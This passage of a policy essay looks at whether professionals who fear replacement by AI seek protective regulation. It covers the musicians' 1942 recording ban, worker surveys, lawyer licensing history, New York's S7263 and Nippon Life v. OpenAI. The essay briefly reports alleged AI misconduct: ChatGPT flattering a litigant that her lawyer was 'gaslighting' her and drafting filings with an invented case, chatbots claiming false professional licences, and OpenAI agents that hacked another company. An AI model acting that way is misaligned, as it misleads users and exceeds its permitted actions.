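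By the five questions, the FDA's own process looks more like a safety rule than a protectionist one. The agency had no income at stake, considered trial data, and changed its decision. The requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional close by is harder to assess. It could save a patient who stopped breathing, but it also removed part of the saving that made the machine attractive, particularly for clinics without such a professional on site. Sedasys's withdrawal from the market did not settle the safety question, because too few patients had used it by then to show how often that backup was needed.

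### The musicians' recording ban

Some threatened workers have asked for money without claiming that the technology replacing them was dangerous. On 1 August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, under its president James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records. Radio stations and jukeboxes were replacing live bands, and Petrillo complained that musicians, unlike other workers, were building the machine that put them out of a job.

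Record companies sold recordings they had stockpiled and recorded singers, who did not belong to the union, with choirs instead of bands. President Roosevelt asked the union to give way, but it did not. Decca settled in September 1943, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts.

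The union claimed no danger to the public, so there was no harm to investigate, and the dispute was over who should pay whom. Listeners had lost two years of new recordings, including much of early bebop, but the settlement itself cost them little. The royalty was a few cents at most, left everyone free to make, sell and buy records, and funded concerts that anyone could attend. A law reserving broadcasts for live bands would also have supported musicians, but it would have hurt listeners far more, and its supporters would probably have had to invent a public danger to get it passed.

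The union's control of the money was more controversial than the royalty. In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, and the musicians stopped recording again the following year. They went back to work once both sides agreed to hand the fund to an independent trustee.

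## Do professionals who fear replacement want AI regulated?

To lobby for AI regulation out of fear of replacement, a translator or radiologist has to do work that AI can do, believe it may replace her, think a law would help, and care enough to act. Researchers have fairly good evidence that people in occupations exposed to AI feel more threatened than others. The evidence on what threatened people want from government is mixed, and very little is known about what they do. Most of the research concerns jobs, welfare or AI regulation in general, and hardly any covers frontier safety law.

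### Who feels threatened

Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026 for *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026). Google DeepMind, an AI developer, supported the work. Respondents with jobs estimated how likely AI was to replace their job within ten years. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This reverses the pattern of earlier automation, which mainly threatened routine manual work, and roughly matches researchers' estimates of which occupations AI can affect most.

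The 40% figure includes people who thought replacement only "somewhat likely" within a decade, and the white-collar group includes clerks, sales staff and farm owners as well as lawyers and doctors. The Indian respondents, whom Jacobs recruited online, were unusually worried about automation, and 84% of them had white-collar jobs. This may account for part of the gap between the two occupational groups. But the survey also found more fear among workers aged 41 or under, which fits the evidence that employers have cut back mostly on hiring young people.

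People can feel threatened without knowing how exposed they are, or know how exposed they are without feeling threatened. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked licensed German tax advisers what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could do. They then showed some of the advisers expert estimates: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw the figures raised their estimates, but more for clerks and assistants than for advisers and auditors.

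Advisers who saw the estimates expected higher revenue and profits, left their hiring plans unchanged, and came to see automation more as an opportunity than as a threat. Most answered as employers, who gain when software lets each clerk serve more clients. A newly trained clerk might have reacted differently to the same estimates. German law also restricts who may practise as a tax adviser, which may have helped the advisers feel safe.

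Many people expect automation to threaten other people's jobs but not their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Their study predates ChatGPT, so the share who worry about their own prospects may well be higher now.

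### Purpose and status as well as pay

If displaced experts only feared losing their income, a government could satisfy them by replacing it. Jacobs sets out why this might fail in a simple model. A worker will agree to leave her job for a yearly payment of

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is her salary, N_W is what she gets from the job besides money, N_NW is what she would get from life without it, and α is the value to her of an extra dollar. Suppose that an editor earns $60,000 and that the purpose and company she finds at work, beyond what she could find elsewhere, are worth $5,000 a year to her. She would need $65,000 to leave willingly. If AI takes her job and the state pays her full salary, she is still $5,000 worse off.

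Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by what they valued most about their jobs to see how common such attachments are. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 26% pay and benefits, 23% community and 17% status. These shares hardly varied with income or between white-collar and manual workers. Respondents then considered a hypothetical guaranteed income in return for quitting, which started at 60% of their salary and rose to 120%. About three-quarters accepted at 100% or less, but a fifth refused even 120%. Workers who put purpose first were more likely to refuse (23%) than those who put pay first (14%).

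After adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics, Jacobs estimated that people wanted only an extra 2% to 6% of salary for giving up purpose, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year for an American on $60,000. By contrast, the workers who valued status most would leave their jobs for the least money. Jacobs suggests that they saw a guaranteed income as a chance to start a business or find more prestigious work. That would be less comforting if AI lowered the prestige of a whole profession at once. The survey also covered only choosing to leave a job for money, which is different from learning that a machine does it as well as you do.

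A practice restriction is more attractive than compensation to a professional who mostly fears losing the work itself, because it reserves the work for humans. This is an inference, since Jacobs did not ask about AI regulation, but it would help explain why a profession might turn down generous compensation and hold out for control over who does the work.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

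Many professionals want AI to take over some of their work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them, assuming it could do the task completely. Before rating a task, they had to consider whether they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. Even so, the average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

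Workers in arts, design and media were far less keen, favouring automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One participant wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or whose loss they thought might threaten their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, but enjoyment mattered at least as much as job security, which fits Jacobs's finding that many people work for more than pay.

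The workers also described in their own words how they imagined using AI. About 28% expressed worry or another negative feeling. Of these, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or ability and 23% feared replacement, so only about 6% of all participants mentioned this fear unprompted. Shao and colleagues collected these answers between January and May 2025. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so workers probably have less reason to doubt their ability and more reason to fear replacement.

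A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), found less enthusiasm for automation. On a five-point scale, the average desire for it was just under 2 in professional work, creative work and medicine, and about 1.5 in mental health. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low scores, since 88% of respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. They wanted more automation where they trusted the AI more, so their reluctance may fade as systems improve. The survey asked about whole areas of life, while Shao and colleagues asked about single tasks, and people may well reject automated medicine but welcome automated appointment letters.

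Many professionals seem to want to choose which tasks they give up. A rule that lets software draft a document but requires a practitioner to approve it would suit them well, because they would do less drudgery while keeping their authority and fees.

### From fear to policy demands

White-collar and manual workers who feel threatened by AI appear to differ in their politics, at least in Britain, where Jacobs asked 1,667 workers additional questions. White-collar workers who felt more threatened leaned further to the economic left, favouring redistribution and tighter control of corporations. This shift was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of felt threat. Manual and service workers showed no clear shift, though the more threatened among them were slightly less likely to call the political and economic system rigged. Across all four countries, felt threat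 was no more closely linked to voting for right-wing or populist parties in one group than in the other. Earlier research had linked automation to support for such parties, mostly among workers in routine jobs.

Jacobs found that people who thought AI likely to replace their own job tended to expect it to have a better effect on national politics than others did. Many of them also expected AI to create work in their industry, so their answers may reflect familiarity with AI as much as fear of it. People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were much more pessimistic about its political effects, especially if they valued purpose. Part of that link may only reflect the similar wording of the questions. Still, the results suggest that people who say AI will replace their job don't necessarily oppose AI.

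None of this shows that fear of AI changes anyone's politics. Jacobs questioned people only once, so we can't tell whether the fear came before the political views. A gloomy person may expect both to lose her job and to be badly governed, and someone who already distrusts large companies may be more likely to believe that AI will replace her. What people value in their work could also depend on how good their job is.

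To separate cause from effect, the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments that gave information to some people and withheld it from others. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that participants also kept their views on trade and immigration, even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. One possible reason, according to *Misattributed blame*, is that people in economic trouble often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little for them.

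Golin and Rauh (2022) got a different result in the United States. Workers told how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation became more supportive of redistribution, though, as Brüll and colleagues also note, they were hardly more inclined to retrain. A finding by Arntz and colleagues may help reconcile the two results. Scientific information about automation reduced people's concerns on average, but it moved their policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. An experiment can therefore find no average effect even though many participants changed their minds.

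These experiments mostly measured support for welfare, taxes or training. Studies closer to regulation asked about slowing technology down. For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed workers in Spain and distinguished policies that compensate workers from policies that slow technology. Most workers viewed new technology at work positively, and few wanted to slow it. Worried workers did want to slow it, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation. Gallego and colleagues call policies that slow technology "protectionist", although they did not examine whether the public would be worse off under them.

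*Technological risk and policy preferences*, from the Institute for the Future of Work, also found that a worker's objective risk of automation did not predict demand for either kind of policy. Worry did predict a wish to slow technology. A campaign that counts on every professional exposed to automation will therefore overestimate its support.

Experience with AI may reduce that support further. In the experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who used generative AI felt no more at risk than others and became less supportive of limiting it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. But trying a helpful tool in an experiment is very different from losing clients to it, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who are already losing work.

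### Who supports AI regulation

The best evidence on AI regulation itself comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages of rules whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects people's choices. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

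Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as their preference for governments over firms, or for international over national rules. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas. For AI in the workplace, however, respondents had no clear preference between rules from governments and from technology firms, which does not help unions that want legislation.

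Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether AI requires regulation at all. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and the belief that AI is risky. Occupation made no significant difference, nor did gender, left-right ideology, or trust in government or technology firms.

The result for occupation does not rule out displaced experts as a distinct constituency. The study used a few broad occupational groups, so it could not distinguish an illustrator from a bank manager. It also held education and income constant. Professionals tend to have more of both, so they may still support regulation more than other people do, just not because of their occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another possible explanation, that worry about displacement is widely shared across occupations.

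An exploratory analysis in the same study came somewhat closer to displaced experts by comparing 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 percentage points smaller in the first group, and the preference for governments over technology firms was about 8.6 points larger. Well-paid professionals thus seem more in favor of governments making the rules than others are, but less concerned that the rules put safety first. However, the group includes executives who profit from AI and leaves out most freelance artists and translators, whose incomes are too low.

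### From opinion to action

There is even less evidence that fear of AI leads to political action. Golin and Rauh found that information about automation made workers more likely to say they would join a union, in the hope of more job protection. This is promising for organisers, but it is easy to say this in a survey, and the study did not follow workers to see whether they joined. Jacobs also measured how people intended to vote rather than actual votes.

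Surveys of individuals may not predict what professions do, since an established association can campaign even when few of its members have thought about AI. Programmers, by contrast, are heavily exposed to AI but weakly organised. The positions associations and unions take in disputes are therefore better evidence of professional influence than opinion polls, though they may reflect the views of leaders and senior members more than those of recent graduates.

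### Wanting AI regulated and wanting frontier safety law

Suppose a lawyer, a novelist and a biosecurity researcher all strongly agree that AI needs regulation. The lawyer wants to stop chatbots from giving legal advice, the novelist wants payment for the use of her books, and the researcher wants developers to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon. A survey would count all three as supporters of AI regulation, although each might not care about the laws the other two want.

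The conjoint experiment has a similar problem. Lundgren and Tallberg offered respondents rules to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", without mentioning powerful models or catastrophic risk. Respondents answering the workplace questions could easily have taken "harms" to include losing a job. People who expected AI to affect them badly at work preferred safety more strongly, but some may have wanted protection from dismissal.

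Fear of replacement gives professionals a reason to support rules that protect their jobs or compensate them, and perhaps rules that slow AI down. It gives them a reason to support frontier safety laws only if they think those laws would do one of these things, or if worrying about their jobs has made them worry about AI more broadly. Both are plausible. The link between perceived risk and support for safety is some evidence for the second, but it is a correlation in the general public, not among professionals specifically.

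Nobody appears to have asked professionals whose work is exposed to AI about both their fear of replacement and their support for frontier safety law. Researchers could do this with a conjoint experiment in which lawyers, nurses, illustrators and programmers choose between policy packages that combine tests for catastrophic risk, limits on who may do professional work, payment for training data and support for displaced workers. They could first tell a random half of the respondents in each profession how much of its work AI could do, then see which rules gained support. If only the limits on professional work gained support, that would suggest safety advocates can expect no more than occasional help from these professions. If tests for catastrophic risk gained support as well, displaced experts would be a real constituency for frontier safety law.

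## Do limits on AI legal advice protect clients or lawyers?

Lawyers can act on a fear of replacement more easily than most professionals, because the existing ban on unauthorised practice may already cover chatbots. Bar associations defend the ban as protection for clients, who may not discover that advice was bad until they lose a case. Critics say it mainly protects lawyers from cheaper competitors. The ban is much older than AI, and its history shows how much evidence of harm lawyers have needed to extend it.

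### From courtroom to office

In the early United States, many states let almost anybody represent someone else in court. Kalish recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) that New Hampshire gave this right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for the plaintiff. The court said the state's licensing law limited who could represent a litigant "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A botched document can lose a good case, so the risk was real, but the ruling's immediate effect was to reject a brief filed for the plaintiff it was meant to protect.

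Later in the century much legal work moved out of the courtroom and into contracts, property sales and estates, and companies began to sell it. New York banned corporations from practising law in 1909, and Illinois followed in 1917. New York's highest court defended the ban in a 1910 case about the Co-operative Law Company, reasoning that a lawyer on a company's payroll answers to the company, whose interests may differ from the client's. This is a real danger, since a trust company that drafts a will has a reason to name itself as executor. But the court's argument did not depend on any count of clients harmed by such divided loyalty.

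Bar associations then organised to enforce the ban. The New York County Lawyers' Association set up a committee on unauthorised practice in 1914. The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, followed in 1930, as the Depression was cutting its members' incomes. By about 1940, some 400 state and local associations had such committees. The committees sued banks, title companies, accountants and estate agents, or negotiated agreements with them about who would do which work. The associations abandoned these agreements around 1980, under pressure from federal antitrust officials.

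The public rarely had a say, but in Arizona it did. In 1961 the state's Supreme Court ruled that estate agents and title companies were practising law when they prepared the documents for a sale. The estate agents campaigned for a constitutional amendment to restore their right to prepare these documents, and in 1962 voters approved it by nearly four to one.

In "Policing the Professional Monopoly" (1981), Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode examined whether this enforcement was a response to harm. She surveyed the bar's committees about the roughly 1,200 inquiries, complaints and investigations they had handled in 1979. Only about 2% came from customers alleging a specific injury. Victims of bad legal advice often don't know that it was bad, so this figure surely understates the harm. It still suggests that injured customers prompted little of the committees' work.

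Some unlicensed advice does serious damage. In much of Latin America a *notario público* is a highly qualified lawyer, and some notaries in the United States have used the title to sell immigration advice they were not competent to give. A client who files the wrong application can be deported. But the lack of a licence is generally a poor guide to quality. In *Legal Advocacy* (1998), Herbert Kritzer compared lawyers with other representatives at hearings on matters such as unemployment benefits, and found that experience with the particular kind of hearing mattered more than a law degree. In England and Wales, where anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, "Contesting Professionalism" (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors with non-lawyers doing the same publicly funded work. The non-lawyers spent longer on each case, and expert reviewers rated their work more highly.

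### Legal software before chatbots

American lawyers challenged legal software well before ChatGPT. In the 1990s a Texas committee on unauthorised practice sued the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in wills, leases and similar forms. A federal judge ruled in 1999 that selling the program in Texas amounted to practising law, and banned its sale there. Within months the state legislature changed the law to permit such products if they carried a clear statement that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

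The North Carolina State Bar reached a compromise with LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents, after years of questioning whether the business was legal. LegalZoom filed an antitrust suit in 2015, a few months after the Supreme Court ruled against the state's dental board for driving out non-dentists who whitened teeth. The two sides settled that October. LegalZoom could keep selling documents if a licensed lawyer reviewed the templates and the company told customers that the forms did not replace a lawyer's advice. Reviewing a template once costs far less than reviewing every customer's document, so the settlement kept a professional check without making each customer pay for an individual review.

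The FTC did not need a licensing law to act against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. This approach penalises a firm for promising more than its product can do, whether a person or software produces the advice. It does not help someone who is misled by a chatbot if the firm behind it made no such promises.

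### What New York's S7263 would have banned

New York came closer than most states to writing a new practice restriction for chatbots. The first Assembly version of the bill, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), covered medical and psychological advice and the professions that the state's education law regulates, but did not mention lawyers. Senator Kristen Gonzalez added legal practice when she introduced the Senate bill, S7263, in April 2025.

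The main clause of *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025) applied to a chatbot's "proprietor", meaning anyone who owns, operates or deploys it. A proprietor could not let the chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime, or the unauthorised practice of law, if a person gave it. The bill did not define "substantive". The clause applied whether or not the chatbot had claimed to be a lawyer, and whether or not its answer was correct.

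A second clause would have let people sue for their actual losses, and also for legal fees if the proprietor had wilfully broken the law. Companies would therefore seldom have owed anything for correct advice, because users could claim only what they had lost. This would have made the bill less protectionist in practice than its main clause suggests. But a company cannot predict which of its chatbot's answers will be wrong and expensive, so the safest response would have been to refuse all legal questions.

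The bill required proprietors to tell users that they were talking to a machine, in text at least as large as the largest on the website, but proprietors could not escape liability by doing so. If disclaimers had protected them, a line of small print could have defeated the bill. However, the rule also left a company that was entirely open about its product as exposed to liability as one that deceived its customers.

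The bill also exempted developers that only license their technology. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would have been liable for ChatGPT's answers. If a tenants' charity had licensed OpenAI's model to build a housing chatbot, the charity would have been liable instead of OpenAI. Holding the charity liable makes sense if it gave the chatbot bad instructions, but much less sense if the underlying model produced a made-up deadline, because only the exempt developer can retrain the model.

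### Who supported the bill, and how it ended

The sponsor presented the bill as a measure against fraud. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she cited chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers. She argued that a chatbot should face the same standard as a person who pretends to be a doctor. Users could still get general information and advice, she wrote, as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional.

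Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) called the bill vague and objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unauthorised practice began. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, made a similar complaint in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*. It pointed out that the text could even apply to a lawyer who used AI to analyse case law, and asked the sponsors to prohibit only impersonation.

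The argument that the bill was protectionist rests on the same mismatch. A law against fraud protects clients from chatbots passed off as lawyers, but the original S7263 would also have protected lawyers from competition with chatbots that gave good advice and were accurately described as AI. This effect does not show that lawyers were behind the bill, and there is little evidence that they were.

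The clearest statement from the organised bar is *Memorandum in Support* (2026), by the New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies, which did not speak for the whole association. The committee supported the bill but had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once, and worried that the bill might discourage legitimate uses of AI. It recommended separate rules for each profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. A profession that only wanted to exclude a competitor would be unlikely to ask for a narrower bill. However, the committee did not object to the word "substantive" or discuss New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer.

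The Senate's technology committee approved the bill by six votes to none in February 2026, StateScoop reported. On 26 May the sponsors rewrote it, largely as the Business Council had asked. The new text, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would only have forbidden operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. It replaced private lawsuits with enforcement by the state's attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day. Operators would not have been liable for users who deliberately got round their safeguards. Disclaimers would still have been no defence. That rule is far easier to justify for impersonation, because a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer can mislead people despite a disclaimer.

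The full Senate never voted on the rewritten bill. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Rules Committee on 5 June, the same day that Roy's *Legislature concludes for '26* (2026) reported the end of the session. The legislature's two-year term expires in December, so a sponsor who wants to revive the bill will have to reintroduce it.

A milder bill from Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate, got further. It passed almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November because it applied to every system regardless of context, including those that produce fiction and art, and so might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms had lobbied against it, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that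 would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

No new statute is in force, so the best-known test of AI legal advice is a lawsuit under an old one. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Its complaint, Nippon Life (2026), concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability cover from the insurer through her employer. She sued when the insurer stopped her benefits, and in January 2024 she settled and gave up any further claim.

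A year later she had doubts about the settlement, and her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened. The insurer alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and that ChatGPT said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied in February 2025.

Nippon Life says she then filed dozens more documents in that case and a second one, all with ChatGPT's help. One cited a court decision that does not exist. Others accused one of the insurer's lawyers of forgery, and he is now among the lawyers suing OpenAI. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000. It wants OpenAI to repay them, pay $10 million in punitive damages, and permanently stop practising law in Illinois.

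The insurer accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break her settlement, helping her abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The last claim relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the era of *Robb v. Smith* and under which "no person" may practise without a licence. The insurer did not plead the 1917 act that bars corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit because the defendant is a company selling a service to the public. The court may therefore have to decide whether a law written for unlicensed individuals covers a company whose software gives the advice.

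OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The company also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so, and that the judge in her own case was responsible for dealing with bad arguments. It denied that ChatGPT could have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require.

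The insurer replied that the defendant is OpenAI, regardless of what ChatGPT is, and that a company is responsible for its product. It cited legal scholars who argue that AI agents behave in ways that courts usually treat as signs of intent, such as persisting and changing strategy. It also quoted OpenAI's description of its own agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, from the company's report on an incident in which they hacked another company.

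Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a legal handbook also helps people without knowing or intending anything. But unlike a handbook, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter, tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her, and draft the motion.

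The case was still pending in October 2026. It is an odd way to protect clients, because the insurer bringing it is the client's opponent. Illinois judges justified licensing in 1841 as protection for the person receiving the advice, but the insurer is using the same law to recover what it spent defending itself against such a person. Insurers, landlords and debt collectors face many people who have no lawyer, and they stand to gain if those people also lose access to chatbots. They belong in any account of who benefits from a practice restriction, even though they are not displaced experts.

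The insurer's complaint about cost is still fair. A lawyer's fee used to limit how many motions an angry litigant could file, and a chatbot removes that limit. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. Courts can penalise false citations and require persistent filers to get permission before filing again, without asking who drafted a document. The order the insurer wants would go much further. Illinois courts have defined legal practice to include "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law, so the order could stop ChatGPT from answering anyone in the state who asks about a lease.

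### How good the advice is

Early chatbots were dangerous to rely on for legal research. "Large Legal Fictions" (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose models on specific questions about federal court cases and found that they gave false answers at least 58% of the time. Products built for lawyers did better because they look up real documents before answering, but "Hallucination-Free?" (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) found that they still gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

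By late 2025, AI systems had outscored lawyers on a test of legal research. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, put about 200 questions to three specialised legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who worked without AI. In its October 2025 *Legal AI Report*, the AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Models have improved considerably since then, so the AI scores probably understate what current systems can do.

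Such tests don't measure how well a tenant fares with a chatbot. Lawyers write the questions and include the facts that matter, whereas a tenant may leave out a fact that decides her case. A user may also steer the chatbot towards the answer she wants. If the insurer's account is accurate, ChatGPT failed Dela Torre mainly by agreeing with her after her own lawyer had given her correct but unwelcome advice. A test of legal research would not detect that mistake.

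### Compared with a lawyer, or with nothing

Dela Torre had a lawyer, but most people with her kind of problem do not. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. The National Center for State Courts (2015) found that at least one side had no lawyer in about three-quarters of the state civil cases it studied. Many defendants do not respond at all. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with data, more than 70% of debt-collection suits ended in a default judgment for the collector.

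A lawyer can make a great difference in an eviction case. "The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance" (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) describes a Massachusetts trial in which some tenants were randomly offered full representation and others got only brief help with their paperwork. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with one-third of the second. A companion trial in another court found no clear benefit from full representation, so the gain depends on the court and the kind of case. Neither trial included a group that got no help, which is the situation most relevant to a ban on chatbots.

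In this invented example, 1,000 tenants with good defences receive eviction notices. One hundred can pay a lawyer and 900 cannot. Tenants keep their homes 90% of the time with a lawyer, 60% with a chatbot, and 30% with no help.

| Situation | Tenants who keep their homes |
|---|---|
| Every tenant has a lawyer | 900 |
| Every tenant relies on the chatbot | 600 |
| Chatbot banned: 100 hire lawyers, 900 have no help | 360 |
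| Chatbot allowed: 100 still hire lawyers, 900 use the chatbot | 630 |

Banning the chatbot wouldn't give the other 900 tenants a lawyer. Under a ban, 360 tenants keep their homes, which is 240 fewer than if everyone had used the chatbot, including those who could have afforded a lawyer. Someone who concludes from the 300 lost homes that the state should ban the chatbot is comparing it only with a lawyer, and not with the help tenants would have under a ban.

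The result depends on how many chatbot users keep their homes and how many tenants could afford a lawyer. If only 20% of chatbot users kept their homes, and every tenant would use the chatbot without a ban, a ban would save 160 homes. If half the tenants could afford a lawyer but all of them would choose the chatbot instead, a ban would make no difference, since 600 would keep their homes either way. A ban is easiest to defend where the chatbot is worse than no advice, or where it mostly draws people away from lawyers they would have hired. Neither seems likely for the debt and housing cases in which most defendants have no lawyer, but both are more plausible for a client like Dela Torre.

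The last row of the table has the best outcome that doesn't require 900 free lawyers. To achieve it, the state has to persuade people who can afford a lawyer to hire one while leaving the chatbot available to everyone else. A prominent warning might help persuade them. The example leaves out burdens on other people, such as landlords who must answer baseless motions, and these would count against the chatbot.

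### Opening the market instead

A few states have loosened their restrictions. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court set up a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved businesses could offer legal services that the usual rules forbid, including advice from non-lawyers and software. The businesses had to report data on their services and complaints. The programme's office recorded about one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because clients often can't recognise bad advice, a problem that also affects Rhode's figure. Utah later narrowed the sandbox, and fewer businesses now take part.

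Arizona went further than Utah on ownership, and since January 2021 has let people who are not lawyers own law firms. It also licenses paraprofessionals to represent clients in some kinds of case. Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues compared the two states in "Legal Innovation After Reform" (2022) and found little sign of serious harm to consumers. They also found that the providers serving the poorest clients tended to use Utah's permission for non-lawyers to give advice. Letting investors own law firms may make legal services more efficient, but it does less for people who cannot pay at all.

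Upsolve, a charity that helps people with debts, wanted to train volunteers such as clergy to give free advice to New Yorkers whom debt collectors had sued. The volunteers would have explained how to fill in the state's one-page answer form. State law classed this as unauthorised practice of law, so in 2022 Upsolve sued the attorney general, arguing that the ban violated the volunteers' freedom of speech. A federal judge agreed and blocked the state from enforcing the law against them. In September 2025 an appeals court overturned his order because he had applied too strict a test, and sent the case back to the lower court.

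Under the appeals court's more lenient test, New York must still show that the ban serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. That may be difficult when the advice is free, the form is a page long and most defendants would otherwise not reply. The case doesn't settle how the law should treat chatbots, whose output may not have the same protection as a volunteer's speech. But it shows that a ban on legal advice can restrict people who have no commercial motive and don't compete with lawyers, since hardly any lawyer would take these cases for a fee.

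In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The system must get the client's approval before each step, and it may not suggest case law, which the regulator considered AI especially likely to invent. The regulator thus let AI do most of the work on a task narrow enough to check, while holding named solicitors responsible for it.

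Licensed lawyers make the same mistakes as the people they want to keep out. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In California, Senator Tom Umberg's bill SB 574, which the state Senate passed in January 2026, would require lawyers to check AI output for accuracy and keep clients' confidential information out of public AI systems. It would also bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to AI. The bill does nothing for people without a lawyer, but it is hard to explain as protectionism because it gives lawyers new duties and no new protection from competition.

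### Applying the five questions

The evidence of harm best supported the narrowest aim of S7263, which was to stop chatbots from posing as lawyers. Gonzalez could point to chatbots that had invented professional licences, and nobody benefits from believing that a chatbot is a lawyer. But the original bill also banned advice from chatbots that made no such claim. To justify that, its supporters needed evidence that users do worse with a chatbot than they would without one, and neither Gonzalez's statement nor the bar committee's memorandum provided any.

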